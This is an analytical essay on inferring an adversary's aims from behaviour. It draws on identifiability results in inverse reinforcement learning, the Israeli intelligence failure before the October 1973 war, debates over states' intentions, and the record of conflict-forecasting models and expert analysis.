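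More observation can help here. If the army pulls out for a few weeks, a group that the patrols were deterring will attack. A group that was waiting for the election will attack then, and a group with no wish to attack won't attack at either time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that watching a rational actor in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, but their own result concerns actors who may not be rational.

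### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an actor by a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the actor's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They assume, unrealistically and in the observer's favour, that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the actor would do in situations that never arise.

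So suppose we know for certain that the group attacks whenever there is no patrol and stays quiet whenever there is one. At least four combinations of planner and reward fit:

| Group | How it chooses | Attack, no patrol | Quiet, no patrol | Attack, patrol | Quiet, patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Picks the highest reward | +6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Perverse | Picks the lowest reward | −6 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
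| Rule-following | Follows standing orders and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contented | Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The calculating group wants to attack, but not if it would lose too much by doing so. The perverse group wants the exact opposite and always picks the action that serves its wishes worst. The rule-following group wants nothing and follows orders, which may come from a founder who died years ago. The contented group is rewarded for whatever it does. All four behave identically in every situation, so we cannot tell them apart by observing more of their behaviour.

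Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy meets this condition.

If we knew the group's whole policy, we could forecast its actions without knowing its aim. We would still need the aim to give the group what it wants, and that is the paper's main concern, since it deals with machines that learn to serve people by watching them. A machine that mistook a calculating person for a perverse one would work against that person's wishes. But analysts have seen a group in only a few situations, and they use its supposed aim to guess what it would do in others. If the government offers money for a ceasefire, the calculating group may well take it, while the rule-following group will follow whatever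 orders it has about money, if any.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Nobody would plan a campaign against the perverse group, because that explanation seems needlessly complicated, and scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation of the same facts. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that this preference doesn't identify the true pair.

Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something. Suppose the shortest program for the true planner and reward takes 1,000 bits. A few extra instructions, say 50 bits, can run that planner on that reward and save the result as a fixed set of orders. This gives a pair in the rule-following group in at most 1,050 bits. A few extra bits can also reverse the sign of the reward and tell the planner to reverse it back, which gives a pair in the perverse group. Both methods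 work on any pair, so even if the true pair is the simplest of all, its rivals are only slightly more complex. The only condition is that the programming language can express such basic steps briefly. The result is the same if complexity includes the program's running time as well as its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is usually much more complex than the rule-following one. It has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large the mistakes were, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. For example, Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choice is rational in a well-known betting puzzle. If they are right, preferring simpler pairs leads towards the wrong answer. But they present this as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is much looser than the proof that the rival pairs are close to the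 simplest possible.

One way to identify an actor's intention is to look at how the actor decided. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which fits two explanations. She may want the money and have judged from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the winning cards. If we could follow her reasoning and understand what each step meant, we could see whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's confidence. For an armed group, the nearest equivalent to following its reasoning is having a planning document or a spy at headquarters.

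### Assumptions about people

People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they choose, beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation. If someone could write the assumptions down, a machine could use them to infer aims from behaviour too.

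The usual attempt is called noisy or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. If attacking is worth v more to the group than staying quiet, then

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βv))

where β is a positive number measuring how reliably the group follows its interests. If the group attacks in one week out of five, βv is about −1.4, so the group would on balance rather not attack. The assumption rules out the perverse group, for which β would be negative. It doesn't separate β from v, so a strong reluctance that the group follows carelessly looks the same as a mild one that it follows carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that getting β wrong is fairly harmless, because it amounts to multiplying every reward by the same number.

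Armstrong and Mindermann report that noisy rationality fits several sets of data on human choices better than perfect rationality. But people's mistakes are often systematic rather than random. If the group's scouts always overestimate the number of soldiers, the group will stay quiet week after week, and the model's estimate of its wish to attack will be low. Skalse and Abate add that the standard models treat gains and losses alike, whereas people tend to give losses more weight. The models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but many people would prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

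Skalse and Abate study how much such errors matter. They find that the noisy rationality model leaves little ambiguity if the inferred reward function only has to work in the environment where the behaviour took place. But none of the three standard models can guarantee that the function will still lead to the right behaviour after the environment changes. Withdrawing the patrols would be such a change, so the general would not have this guarantee.

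They also prove that a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can produce a large error in the inferred rewards. Suppose the group values a reward next week at 90% of the same reward today, and that fighters who enter a village always leave a week later. A reward of 90 for entering and a penalty of 100 for leaving then cancel out, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. A group with these preferences would behave just like one that didn't care about villages.

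If an analyst assumes a discount rate of 91%, a reward of 91 and a later penalty of 100 cancel out. Behaviour can't rule out such a pair, so an algorithm may include it in its answer. But at the group's real rate of 90%, each visit would be worth 91 − 90 = 1, and the inferred rewards would imply that the group enjoys marching in and out of villages. If we multiply both numbers by a thousand, this imaginary pleasure outweighs everything the group actually wants.

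An algorithm that preferred small rewards would avoid this example. The theorem shows that such errors are possible, not that they are common. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. This is more encouraging than the theorem and suggests that better psychology would help.

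Later work relaxes one assumption at a time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people who discount the future unevenly. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer goals from behaviour instead of assuming how people choose. This requires training examples with known goals, which are easy to make in a simulation but scarce for insurgents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the actor's policy stays the same over time, which is surely false of a group that learns from its losses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for an actor who is slightly mistaken about the task, but it still requires that some reward close to the true one explains the behaviour, so it would not cover a group whose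 scouts badly misinform it.

### The exercises before October 1973

These methods also assume that the actor behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. In 1973, Egypt and Syria knew that Israel was watching them. Their attack on Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights on 6 October took Israel almost completely by surprise.

The Egyptian army regularly held exercises called Tahrir near the border. Lim notes that their predictability had strengthened the Israeli belief that war was not close. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, Tahrir 41, which began on 1 October 1973, was cover for the attack. The army called up reserves, cancelled leave and moved ammunition to the canal, and Israeli military intelligence took all of this to be part of the exercise.

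A false alarm that spring made matters worse. In April Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian insider who spied for Israel's Mossad, warned that war would begin in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence judged this very unlikely and was right. On 3 October its head of research reminded the prime minister of that success. But many of the artillery units and much of the bridging equipment had stayed near the canal after the Egyptian exercise ended in May.

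A machine learning model trained on the earlier exercises would probably have done no better, because all its examples would have ended without an attack. Suppose there had been 20 earlier exercises. A standard rule of thumb adds two imaginary ones, one with an attack and one without, and puts the chance of an attack during the next exercise at 1 in 22, or about 5%. Egypt chose when to hold its exercises, so they were not like rolls of a die, for which this estimate would be reasonable. If Egypt was sure to hold one that October whether or not it planned to attack, the exercise itself was no evidence either way.

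Better evidence comes from events that would be odd if the exercise were only an exercise. On 5 October Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers from Egypt and Syria. Suppose an analyst had put the chance of war at 10%, and thought such an evacuation had a 50% chance of happening before a war and a 2% chance otherwise. The chance of war would then rise to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.05 / 0.068, or about 74%.

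Israeli military intelligence knew about the evacuation and still reported a "low probability" of war. According to Tablet magazine, the CIA noted in a briefing the same day that the exercises looked larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but did not interpret them as preparations for an attack.

In *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the CIA historian Penney (2012) traces part of the mistake to what he calls the "rational actor" fallacy. Analysts thought that neither Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, nor his Syrian counterpart would start a war he expected to lose. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they had a plausible planner and the wrong reward. An attack made more sense as a way to restore Arab prestige, or to make other countries step in and press for a settlement, than as a way to win battles. The analysts had thought of this explanation but gave it too little weight.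 In a May 1973 estimate, the CIA had written that if Egypt did attack, it would be "in spite of the military consequences".

It is hard to know how much of the pattern Egypt planned. Mansour (2023), in *Strategic deception in the October War*, an admiring account by an Egyptian researcher, describes a deception plan that extended far beyond the army. Egypt sent ministers abroad and announced that Princess Margaret, the sister of Queen Elizabeth II, would visit Cairo on 7 October. Mansour also includes Sadat's expulsion of about 20,000 Soviet military experts in July 1972, but says Egypt began to carry out the plan only that October. Deceptions may look more orderly once they have worked. Some of what misled analysts may not have been planned as deception. Penney includes Sadat's earlier threats of war, because he had "cried wolf" so often, but Mansour attributes those threats mainly to pressure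 at home.

### Tests that an adversary can see

Because adversaries can engineer correlations, Elin concludes that analysts need more than the records when these don't identify an effect, such as an instrument or a modest intervention. Elin adds that analysts should treat each side's strategy as an intervention and ask how the other side will adapt to it.

In the quiet district, the army could cancel patrols in randomly chosen weeks. If the group attacks in those weeks, the patrols were probably deterring it. But if the group suspects a test, it may hold back in the hope that the army will withdraw for good, and it will then look as if it has no wish to attack. Choosing the weeks at random still prevents confounding, but the group may respond differently to a short test than to a real withdrawal. A longer gap in the patrols is a better test, because the group would have to give up more opportunities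 to attack, but it also leaves the villagers unprotected for longer.

### Rosato's case for pessimism

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks that great powers can never be confident that their rivals have peaceful intentions. By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 Belfer Center policy brief, he argues that only a handful of people know such plans, and they have good reasons to hide them. A state that plans to attack wants to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may want to deter others by looking dangerous.

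Rosato reviews the indirect evidence of states' intentions and finds all of it weak. Historians with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Even if they agreed, their answer would not reveal Germany's plans, because a state that wants only security may seek it by destroying its rivals. States seldom disarm far enough to prove peaceful intentions, and most weapons can serve for both attack and defence. Past restraint is a good guide only while the same leaders face the same circumstances. Plans also change, so even perfect knowledge of what a government intends today would not show what it will intend in ten years.

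In a 2021 book, Rosato tested this against five cases in which great powers are supposed to have trusted each other, including Britain and the United States around 1900 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. In a favourable review, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Irfan (2023) reports that Rosato found that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other in all five. Irfan questions whether a state can have intentions the way a person does, since it is unclear how the minds of several leaders combine into one.

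The cases are good evidence that governments rarely feel sure of one another, but weaker evidence that they learn nothing. An analyst who raises the estimated chance of peaceful intentions from 50% to 80% is still far from confident, but the change might justify a smaller army. Rosato's argument is strongest against the claim that governments can be certain of each other's intentions. His prediction that American and Chinese rivalry is "virtually inevitable" also requires the remaining doubt to be large enough, and the harm from misplaced trust great enough, to outweigh the harm from an arms race.

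### Costly signals and leaders' pasts

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a reply to Rosato, published in the same journal as his original article. Kydd is one of several theorists who think states can reveal their intentions through costly signals, which are words or actions that a state with different intentions would lose too much by imitating.

Suppose other countries will trust any state that opens its nuclear plants to inspectors, and that this trust is worth 5 to the state. A peaceful state loses 2 from inspections, in money and inconvenience. A state that is secretly building a bomb loses 8, because inspectors would probably find the bomb programme. Only the peaceful state gains by letting inspectors in, so doing so signals peaceful intentions. If the bomb-builder is good at hiding things and loses only 3, both states will let inspectors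 in and the signal won't distinguish them. Applying the theory therefore requires estimating how much a liar would lose by sending the signal, which depends on facts that a liar will try to conceal.

In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) tested whether such signals work in practice. Nuclear technology suits the question because the same plants can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. Fuhrmann examined which countries capable of making bomb material became targets of other states in military disputes. Whether a country became a target was not statistically related to three signals that should have mattered: public statements about wanting a bomb, commitments not to build one, and heavy investment in nuclear power. But countries whose leaders were former rebels were significantly more likely to become targets.

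Fuhrmann's explanation is that governments use a leader's past as a shortcut and see former rebels as aggressive and unreliable. The evidence is indirect because the study measures disputes, not beliefs. Former rebels may also tend to govern countries that already have hostile neighbours, in which case the association would partly reflect confounding. The study also doesn't test whether governments' impressions are accurate, and the paper's examples show that they can be wrong in either direction. In 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, and two years later India carried out a nuclear test. In 2002 the United States overestimated Iraq's weapons.

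Fuhrmann cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's work as part of a broader literature on how governments misread each other's messages. If that literature is right, a signal may fail even when a liar could not have sent it, because the intended audience is paying attention to something else. In that case the information exists but governments don't use it, which is a different problem from the one Rosato describes.

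### What human sources can reach

Many intelligence officers would reply to Rosato that a state can learn another government's intentions by recruiting someone inside it. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) states that technology is good at monitoring what adversaries do, but that only human sources can reliably reveal what they intend. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), written by a former CIA case officer, lists foreign leaders' intentions among the things that other methods will still be unable to uncover, however much AI improves those methods. Both arguments come from people who know the work well, but neither publication offers a test of the claim.

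The 1973 war is one test, with mixed results. Marwan had told the Mossad that Sadat would not attack without long-range bombers and Scud missiles, and Israel based its confidence on this. After the false alarm in the spring, he reported that Sadat had changed his mind and now thought air defence missiles would be enough, but Israeli military intelligence kept to the earlier version. On the night before the war, Marwan warned that the attack would come the next day at 6 p.m., but it came at 2 p.m. Another source gave the CIA a detailed Syrian plan of attack a week before the war, while a Syrian officer said that the build-up was defensive.

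Access to the right person mattered a great deal. After the war, Israel questioned its Egyptian prisoners and found that 95% had learned of the attack only that morning. Of 18 captured colonels, only four had known two days before it. A spy in an ordinary Egyptian unit would have believed it was an exercise and reported it as one.

A spy's aims also have to be inferred. Brookings notes that most experts think Marwan was a genuine Israeli agent, while most Egyptians are convinced that he was deceiving Israel on Egypt's behalf. His behaviour fits both accounts to some extent, since a double agent must supply a lot of accurate information to be believed.

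Mulligan expects AI to make such problems harder, because a source who has lost access to secrets can use a language model to invent plausible ones. AI may also help to catch liars. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. If it were right about 90% of liars and 90% of honest sources, and 5 in 100 sources were lying, it would flag an average of 4.5 liars and 9.5 honest sources in every 100. About two-thirds of the people flagged would therefore be innocent. The system would also fail to flag a source who sincerely believed in the exercise.

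### Predicting the next act and knowing the aim

Skalse and Abate point out that a program that only has to imitate someone can use a false account of that person's aims, as long as the account helps it to imitate. Some military decisions can also be made without knowing a group's true aims. Suppose the general thinks there is a 50% chance that the patrols are deterring the group, a 20% chance that the group is waiting for the election, and a 30% chance that it has no wish to attack. If the patrols stay, all three explanations predict another quiet week, so the officer who stations the ambulances doesn't need to know which is right. If the patrols leave, there is a 50% chance of an attack soon afterwards, and a 70% chance by the end of election day. The general can't estimate either figure from the district's quiet record, because the patrols were there the whole time.

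Knowing an actor's aim is not enough to predict the next act either. Egypt said openly that it wanted the Sinai back. In October 1973, Israel needed to know whether and when Sadat would fight for it, since he could have pursued the same aim through another year of diplomacy.

Sadat's aim became important again once the fighting had started. If he had wanted to destroy Israel, his failure to do so would have been a reason to expect another war, but if he had attacked to force a settlement, it made sense to offer him talks. Penney writes that the war made Sadat more popular than he had ever been, and that this later enabled him to seek peace with Israel. Someone could have predicted the exact hour of the attack without knowing that it might lead to peace.

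## What do theory and qualitative expertise add?

The Israeli analysts who misjudged Egypt in 1973 were specialists, and their theory of what Sadat needed before he would fight helped mislead them. The four positions disagree on how much an analysis needs specialists. If correlation is enough, an analysis can mostly do without them. On the interpretive view, only someone who knows a society well can say what its members were doing.

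### A division of labour

Lim proposes a framework for strategic intelligence that combines three sources of knowledge. Large datasets provide correlations, including some that nobody thought to look for. Experts on a country or subject use their knowledge of its history, politics and language to turn a correlation into a causal account. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose, describes the constraints under which each side acts. Lim gives experts the leading role and would use game theory only to guide and refine their work, since real leaders are often less calculating than the theory assumes.

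A small example shows what game theory can add. Each day the army can guard either a town or a village, and insurgents attack one of the two. An attack is worth 3 to the insurgents if it hits the town unguarded, 1 if it hits the village unguarded, and nothing if the target is guarded. The army loses whatever the insurgents gain. Either side would do worse if it were predictable, so both have to randomise. The army does best to guard the town on three days out of four, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the insurgents (0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1). By a similar calculation, the insurgents attack the village on three days out of four.

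The records would show that nine out of ten successful attacks hit the village. An officer who trusted the pattern might conclude that the insurgents prefer villages and move the soldiers there, leaving the more valuable target open. The theory can't supply the payoffs of 3 and 1, which have to come from someone who knows what the insurgents would gain in each place.

The same dependence appears in *Qualitative Analysis for the Intelligence Community* (Skinner, 2011), which looks back at the Iranian revolution of 1979 using a theory that leaders act mainly to stay in power, and so have to satisfy the groups that keep them there. One such group was the bazaar merchants, who controlled more than two-thirds of Iran's domestic wholesale trade. They kept their shops open when the shah put down a student uprising in 1975. Many suffered after he imposed price controls that August, and in 1977 they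 joined religious groups in protest and closed their shops en masse.

An analyst with this theory in mind would have taken the closures seriously. But the theory doesn't specify which groups a particular shah depends on, so an analyst who knew only the theory might have watched the oil elite instead. Skinner also warns that such cases look much simpler in hindsight.

### What experts contribute

Before anyone fits a model, someone has to decide which variables to record. In the hundred districts, good roads could account for the whole apparent effect of patrols, but only an analyst who had thought of roads would have recorded them.

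Using a dataset also requires knowing what its records mean. *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* (Murphy, Sharpe and Huang, 2024) compares two leading datasets on the number of civilians killed in Mexico in 2021. ACLED, which collects reports of political violence worldwide, gives 6,739, while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program gives 28. The figures differ because ACLED's rules include killings by unnamed armed groups and Uppsala's don't. Records can also be wrong. An automated system that codes news reports once recorded a hippo attack at Victoria Falls as a clash between Zimbabwe and the United States.

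Experts can also rule out arrows in a causal graph. Five variables can form 29,281 different graphs without loops. If an expert knows the order in which the variables take their values, only 1,024 remain, and ruling out five of the ten arrows that order allows leaves 32. The expert doesn't need to estimate the size of any effect to do this. But the expert may be wrong about an arrow, and the data may not reveal the mistake. An expert who has a 95% chance of being right about each of the five arrows, independently, has only a 77% chance of being right about all of them.

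Several experts may catch one another's mistakes. Monash Lens' *Bayesian networks research helping intelligence analysts get it right* describes BARD, a project funded by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. A group of analysts first discusses which variables matter and builds a graph of their relationships. Each member then writes a solution, and a facilitator collects the best parts and sends them back to the group for debate. The members stay anonymous so that nobody defers to the most senior person. Software does the calculations. Kevin Korb, who led the project, said that IARPA wanted explanations and had no interest in programs that could only predict.

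In an experiment Korb's team reported in 2020, groups using BARD did far better on three reasoning problems than individuals using ordinary office software. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of working in a group. The researchers also wrote the problems, so each had a known correct answer, unlike questions about an insurgency.

### Process tracing

Experts can also say which rival explanations deserve a test. Process tracing means testing rival explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. Suppose the general wants to know whether the insurgents' leaders ordered an attack on a village or the local commander acted on his own. An analyst at first considers the two equally likely. Soldiers then capture the leaders' headquarters, and the analyst searches the papers for a written order.

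If the leaders did order the attack, the analyst expects to find such a document 60% of the time, because leaders give some orders by word of mouth and burn others. If they didn't, the chance is 5%, since they might have written an order afterwards to take the credit. When the document turns up, the chance that they ordered the attack rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.3 / 0.325, or about 92%.

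When a full search fails, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.2 / 0.675, or about 30%.

The search has to cover all the papers. If the analyst reads only half of them, the chances of finding the order are 30% and 2.5%, and failing to find it lowers the estimate only to 42%.

Other evidence is more informative when it is absent. Leaders who ordered the attack must have been in contact with the commander, so suppose that a complete radio log would show contact 99% of the time if they gave the order and 50% of the time if they didn't. Finding contact raises the probability that they ordered the attack only from 50% to 66%, but finding none cuts it to 2%. Political scientists call this a hoop test, because an explanation has to pass through the hoop to remain plausible. They call a document a smoking gun if it would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation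 were true.

The likelihoods rarely come from a table of past cases. Suppose the army holds papers on ten earlier attacks that the leaders certainly ordered, and the papers include written orders for six. That supports the figure of 60%, but with only ten cases the true rate could easily be 30% or 80%. The difference doesn't matter much if the order turns up, because the probability that the leaders ordered the attack is still 86% with a rate of 30%, and 94% with a rate of 80%.

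The 5% matters far more and is harder to estimate. A second analyst may remember that these leaders often claim attacks they had nothing to do with, and put the chance of a backdated order at 30%. The document then raises that analyst's estimate only to 67%. A third may accept both of the first analyst's likelihoods but start from 10% instead of 50%, knowing that the commander ignores his superiors. The same document then raises the estimate to 57%.

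Writing the numbers down shows where the analysts disagree, though it doesn't settle such disagreements. The first two analysts can stop arguing about the attack and look into how often the leaders backdate orders, which they might learn from more captured papers.

The calculation can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a prisoner says the leaders ordered the attack, and an analyst counts his statement as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the document. The estimate rises to over 99%. But if the prisoner knows about the order only from reading the same document, the estimate should have stayed at 92%.

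### Forecasting conflict without theories of conflict

Theories of conflict have so far helped surprisingly little to predict it, though good ones presumably should. VIEWS, a well-known forecasting system, estimates where people will die in armed conflict. Its 2020 version used political, economic and geographical data as well as past violence. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network, HydraNet, on past deaths alone, arranged as monthly maps with squares about 55 kilometres across. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the squares where violence occurs above the others. Guessing would score about 0.005.

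| Type of violence in Africa, 2016–2018 | No change from the present | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a government | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Between other armed groups | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Against civilians | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |

HydraNet did best on the measure it was built to maximise. But its Brier score for violence involving a government was 0.009, worse than the 0.005 for VIEWS and the 0.007 for the forecast of no change.

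Even simpler methods have done well. In 2023 the Oslo peace research institute PRIO launched a contest to forecast conflict deaths, which drew entries from 13 research institutions. The organisers' own benchmark, Conflictology, led the February 2025 rankings. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier and colleagues, 2025) explains that it only reuses the death counts of the previous 12 months. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that models beat a baseline in an earlier contest, and that very simple models were among the successful ones.

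*Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (Chadefaux and Schincariol, 2025) finds that models that use only data on recent violence match or beat more complex ones, and that adding slow-changing social and economic conditions often doesn't help or makes forecasts worse. The paper concludes that internal feedback and short-term adaptation, rather than those conditions, drive conflict.

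The forecasts alone can't establish that. Suppose drought starts violence and violence then keeps itself going. Last year, violence occurred in 60% of dry districts and 20% of wet ones. This year, it occurs in 70% of the districts that had it last year and 10% of the rest, whatever the weather. Adding rainfall data to a model that already includes last year's violence doesn't improve its forecasts. Yet violence now affects 46% of dry districts and 22% of wet ones, and if drought is the only reason for the difference, better irrigation two years ago would have prevented much of the violence in the dry districts.

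von der Maase makes a related point. Past deaths may predict well partly because they stand in for causes that nobody measures in enough detail, such as a broken ceasefire or the collapse of a local authority.

### Comparing theories with machine learning

In *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) tested two explanations of communal violence in West Africa, such as the clashes between farmers and herders in Nigeria. The first is environmental problems, including drought and the loss of farmland, and the second is governance problems, including favouritism and weak local institutions. They trained random forests on data from 2012 to 2019 and tested them on data from 2020.

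When Mittermaier and Gottwick's models had no information about past violence, both sets of variables improved the forecasts, and the environmental ones helped more. Once the models included past violence, neither set made a real difference. Running the same model twice often changed the score more than adding a theory's variables did.

They then divided each of the full model's predictions into contributions from the different variables. Unlike the earlier comparison, which favoured the environmental theory, this one showed that governance mattered considerably more to the predictions than the environment. Trust in local government and traditional leaders had the largest effects on predictions for early 2020.

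Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer the second comparison, because a model that ignores past violence represents the world badly. They argue that including the theories' variables shifts some of the predictive power from past violence "back to its root causes". This claim goes further than the method allows, because the contributions show only what the model relied on. People may distrust their local government, for example, because it failed to stop earlier attacks. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), another forecasting paper, warns against confusing a variable's predictive relevance with its causal importance.

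Their earlier use of expertise, to choose a dataset, is easier to defend. They chose ACLED over the Uppsala data because it recorded much more violence in the parts of Nigeria that qualitative accounts describe as centres of the farmer-herder conflict. Without those accounts, they would have had less reason to prefer either dataset.

In *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025) at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna examined whether data could also supply the categories. They grouped violent events in Africa into 5,659 chains and sorted these by 22 background measures, such as population, roads and rainfall. Three types kept appearing, which they named major unrest (which includes Boko Haram's insurgency), local conflict, and sporadic and spillover events.

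Knowing a conflict's type helps little in predicting how bad it will be. Uncertainty about a conflict's size was about 1.3 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and knowing the type reduced it by less than 0.1 bits. This seems odd, because the researchers describe major unrest as widespread and long-lasting, but that type presumably also includes many small, short conflicts alongside memorable ones like Boko Haram.

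Kushwaha and colleagues suggest that labels such as "civil war" are a poor guide to a conflict's eventual size. But they tested types built from background conditions, whereas an expert who calls a conflict a civil war also knows who is fighting and what they want. Complexity Science Hub's *Data-Driven Analysis Reveals Three Archetypes of Armed Conflicts* (2026) presents the new types more modestly, as a complement to expert labels.

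*What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) found that the best model of international conflict used only past outcomes, and it offered two explanations for weak results like these. Conflict may be so noisy that even correct theories predict it badly, or the theories may be missing a major cause, and we can't tell which from forecasting scores.

### New wars

Past violence can't predict a war in a country that has had none. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) adds that models based on past violence are poor at detecting an escalation until the trend is already in the data. PRIO's *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* reviews nine years of forecasts published by the institute's researchers and describes them as reasonably accurate overall, though they missed some important regional shifts. One of the institute's models gave Syria less than a 0.05% chance of violence, according to MIT Technology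 Review, but civil war broke out there in March 2011.

Cederman and Weidmann (2017), in *Predicting armed conflict*, credit the field with substantial progress but think big data alone won't solve the problem. Algorithms that scan social media may detect rising tension, but few tense situations turn into wars, and predicting which ones will, and when and where, is much harder. Cederman and Weidmann want theory to guide what researchers predict and which data they use.

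Experts also have trouble spotting new wars. Lim cites a 1983 review, written for the head of the CIA, of failures to foresee events such as the Iranian revolution and the split between China and the Soviet Union. It found that analysts had no good way of dealing with breaks from precedent.

### The record of expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known test of expert forecasts in 2005. Over nearly two decades, he had asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for about 28,000 forecasts, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people from other fields, and no group clearly beat simple rules that projected the recent past forward.

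Those rules are similar to the benchmark that led the PRIO contest, so much the same kind of rule has outperformed both experts and elaborate models. Tetlock also found large differences among the experts. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ones. They did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, where knowing more seems to have helped them find reasons to believe what they already thought.

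This evidence concerns forecasts, and an expert can explain last year's coup correctly without being able to predict the next one. But unlike forecasters, experts who only explain events may never find out that they were wrong.

### Trials of structured analysis

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct experts' biases with structured methods. The most prominent is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Analysts list all the reasonable explanations, mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 1973 this method might have helped analysts notice how little the Egyptian exercise proved.

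Skinner noted in 2011 that researchers disagreed about whether such techniques improve analysis, though agencies remained committed to teaching them. In an experiment published in 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that Heuer's method reduced bias towards a favoured explanation, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a trial with intelligence analysts. Analysts who had just learned the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of colleagues who used no particular method. The researchers cut the error by 61% when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged them across analysts.

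Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The full method might work better, but if professionals don't follow it just after learning it, it is unlikely to help much when they are working to deadlines.

One possible weakness is that the method counts inconsistent evidence without measuring how inconsistent it is. In the process tracing example, a missing document and a missing radio contact both count against the theory that the leaders ordered the attack, but the first lowers the estimate to 30% and the second to 2%.

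### Many analysts, one dataset

Experts also disagree when they have the same data. In a study that Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published in 2018, 29 teams used one dataset to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, as odds ratios where 1 means no difference. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior expectations accounted for the differences.

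Nate Breznau and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2022, asking 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' models implied that it clearly does, about a sixth implied the opposite, and the rest showed no clear effect. The researchers recorded each team's decisions, such as which variables to include, but these explained very little of the variation in results.

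Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued in 2021 that the red-card teams had been answering different questions. If so, the experts' disagreement about which assumptions to make is weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that causal conclusions need such assumptions. Some teams had estimated whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall. Others had held constant factors such as a player's position, to estimate whether dark-skinned players get more than light-skinned players in the same role. If clubs tend to put dark-skinned players in positions that involve more fouls, different answers to these questions can both be right. When Auspurg and Brüderl settled on one question and used causal reasoning to choose the variables, the estimates fell within a narrow range.

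### Forecasts, explanations and questions

Expertise has helped least with routine forecasts where there is a recent record of violence to extrapolate from. It may help more when that record is about to stop being a reliable guide, but Tetlock's results are a reason to ask for evidence from each expert who claims that theirs does.

The case for expertise is stronger in explanation, because an algorithm can't weigh an explanation that nobody has proposed or recognise a backdated order as a familiar trick. Experts can propose explanations and recognise such tricks, but they do so unevenly. The trials suggest that experts should write down their probabilities separately and let someone else average them.

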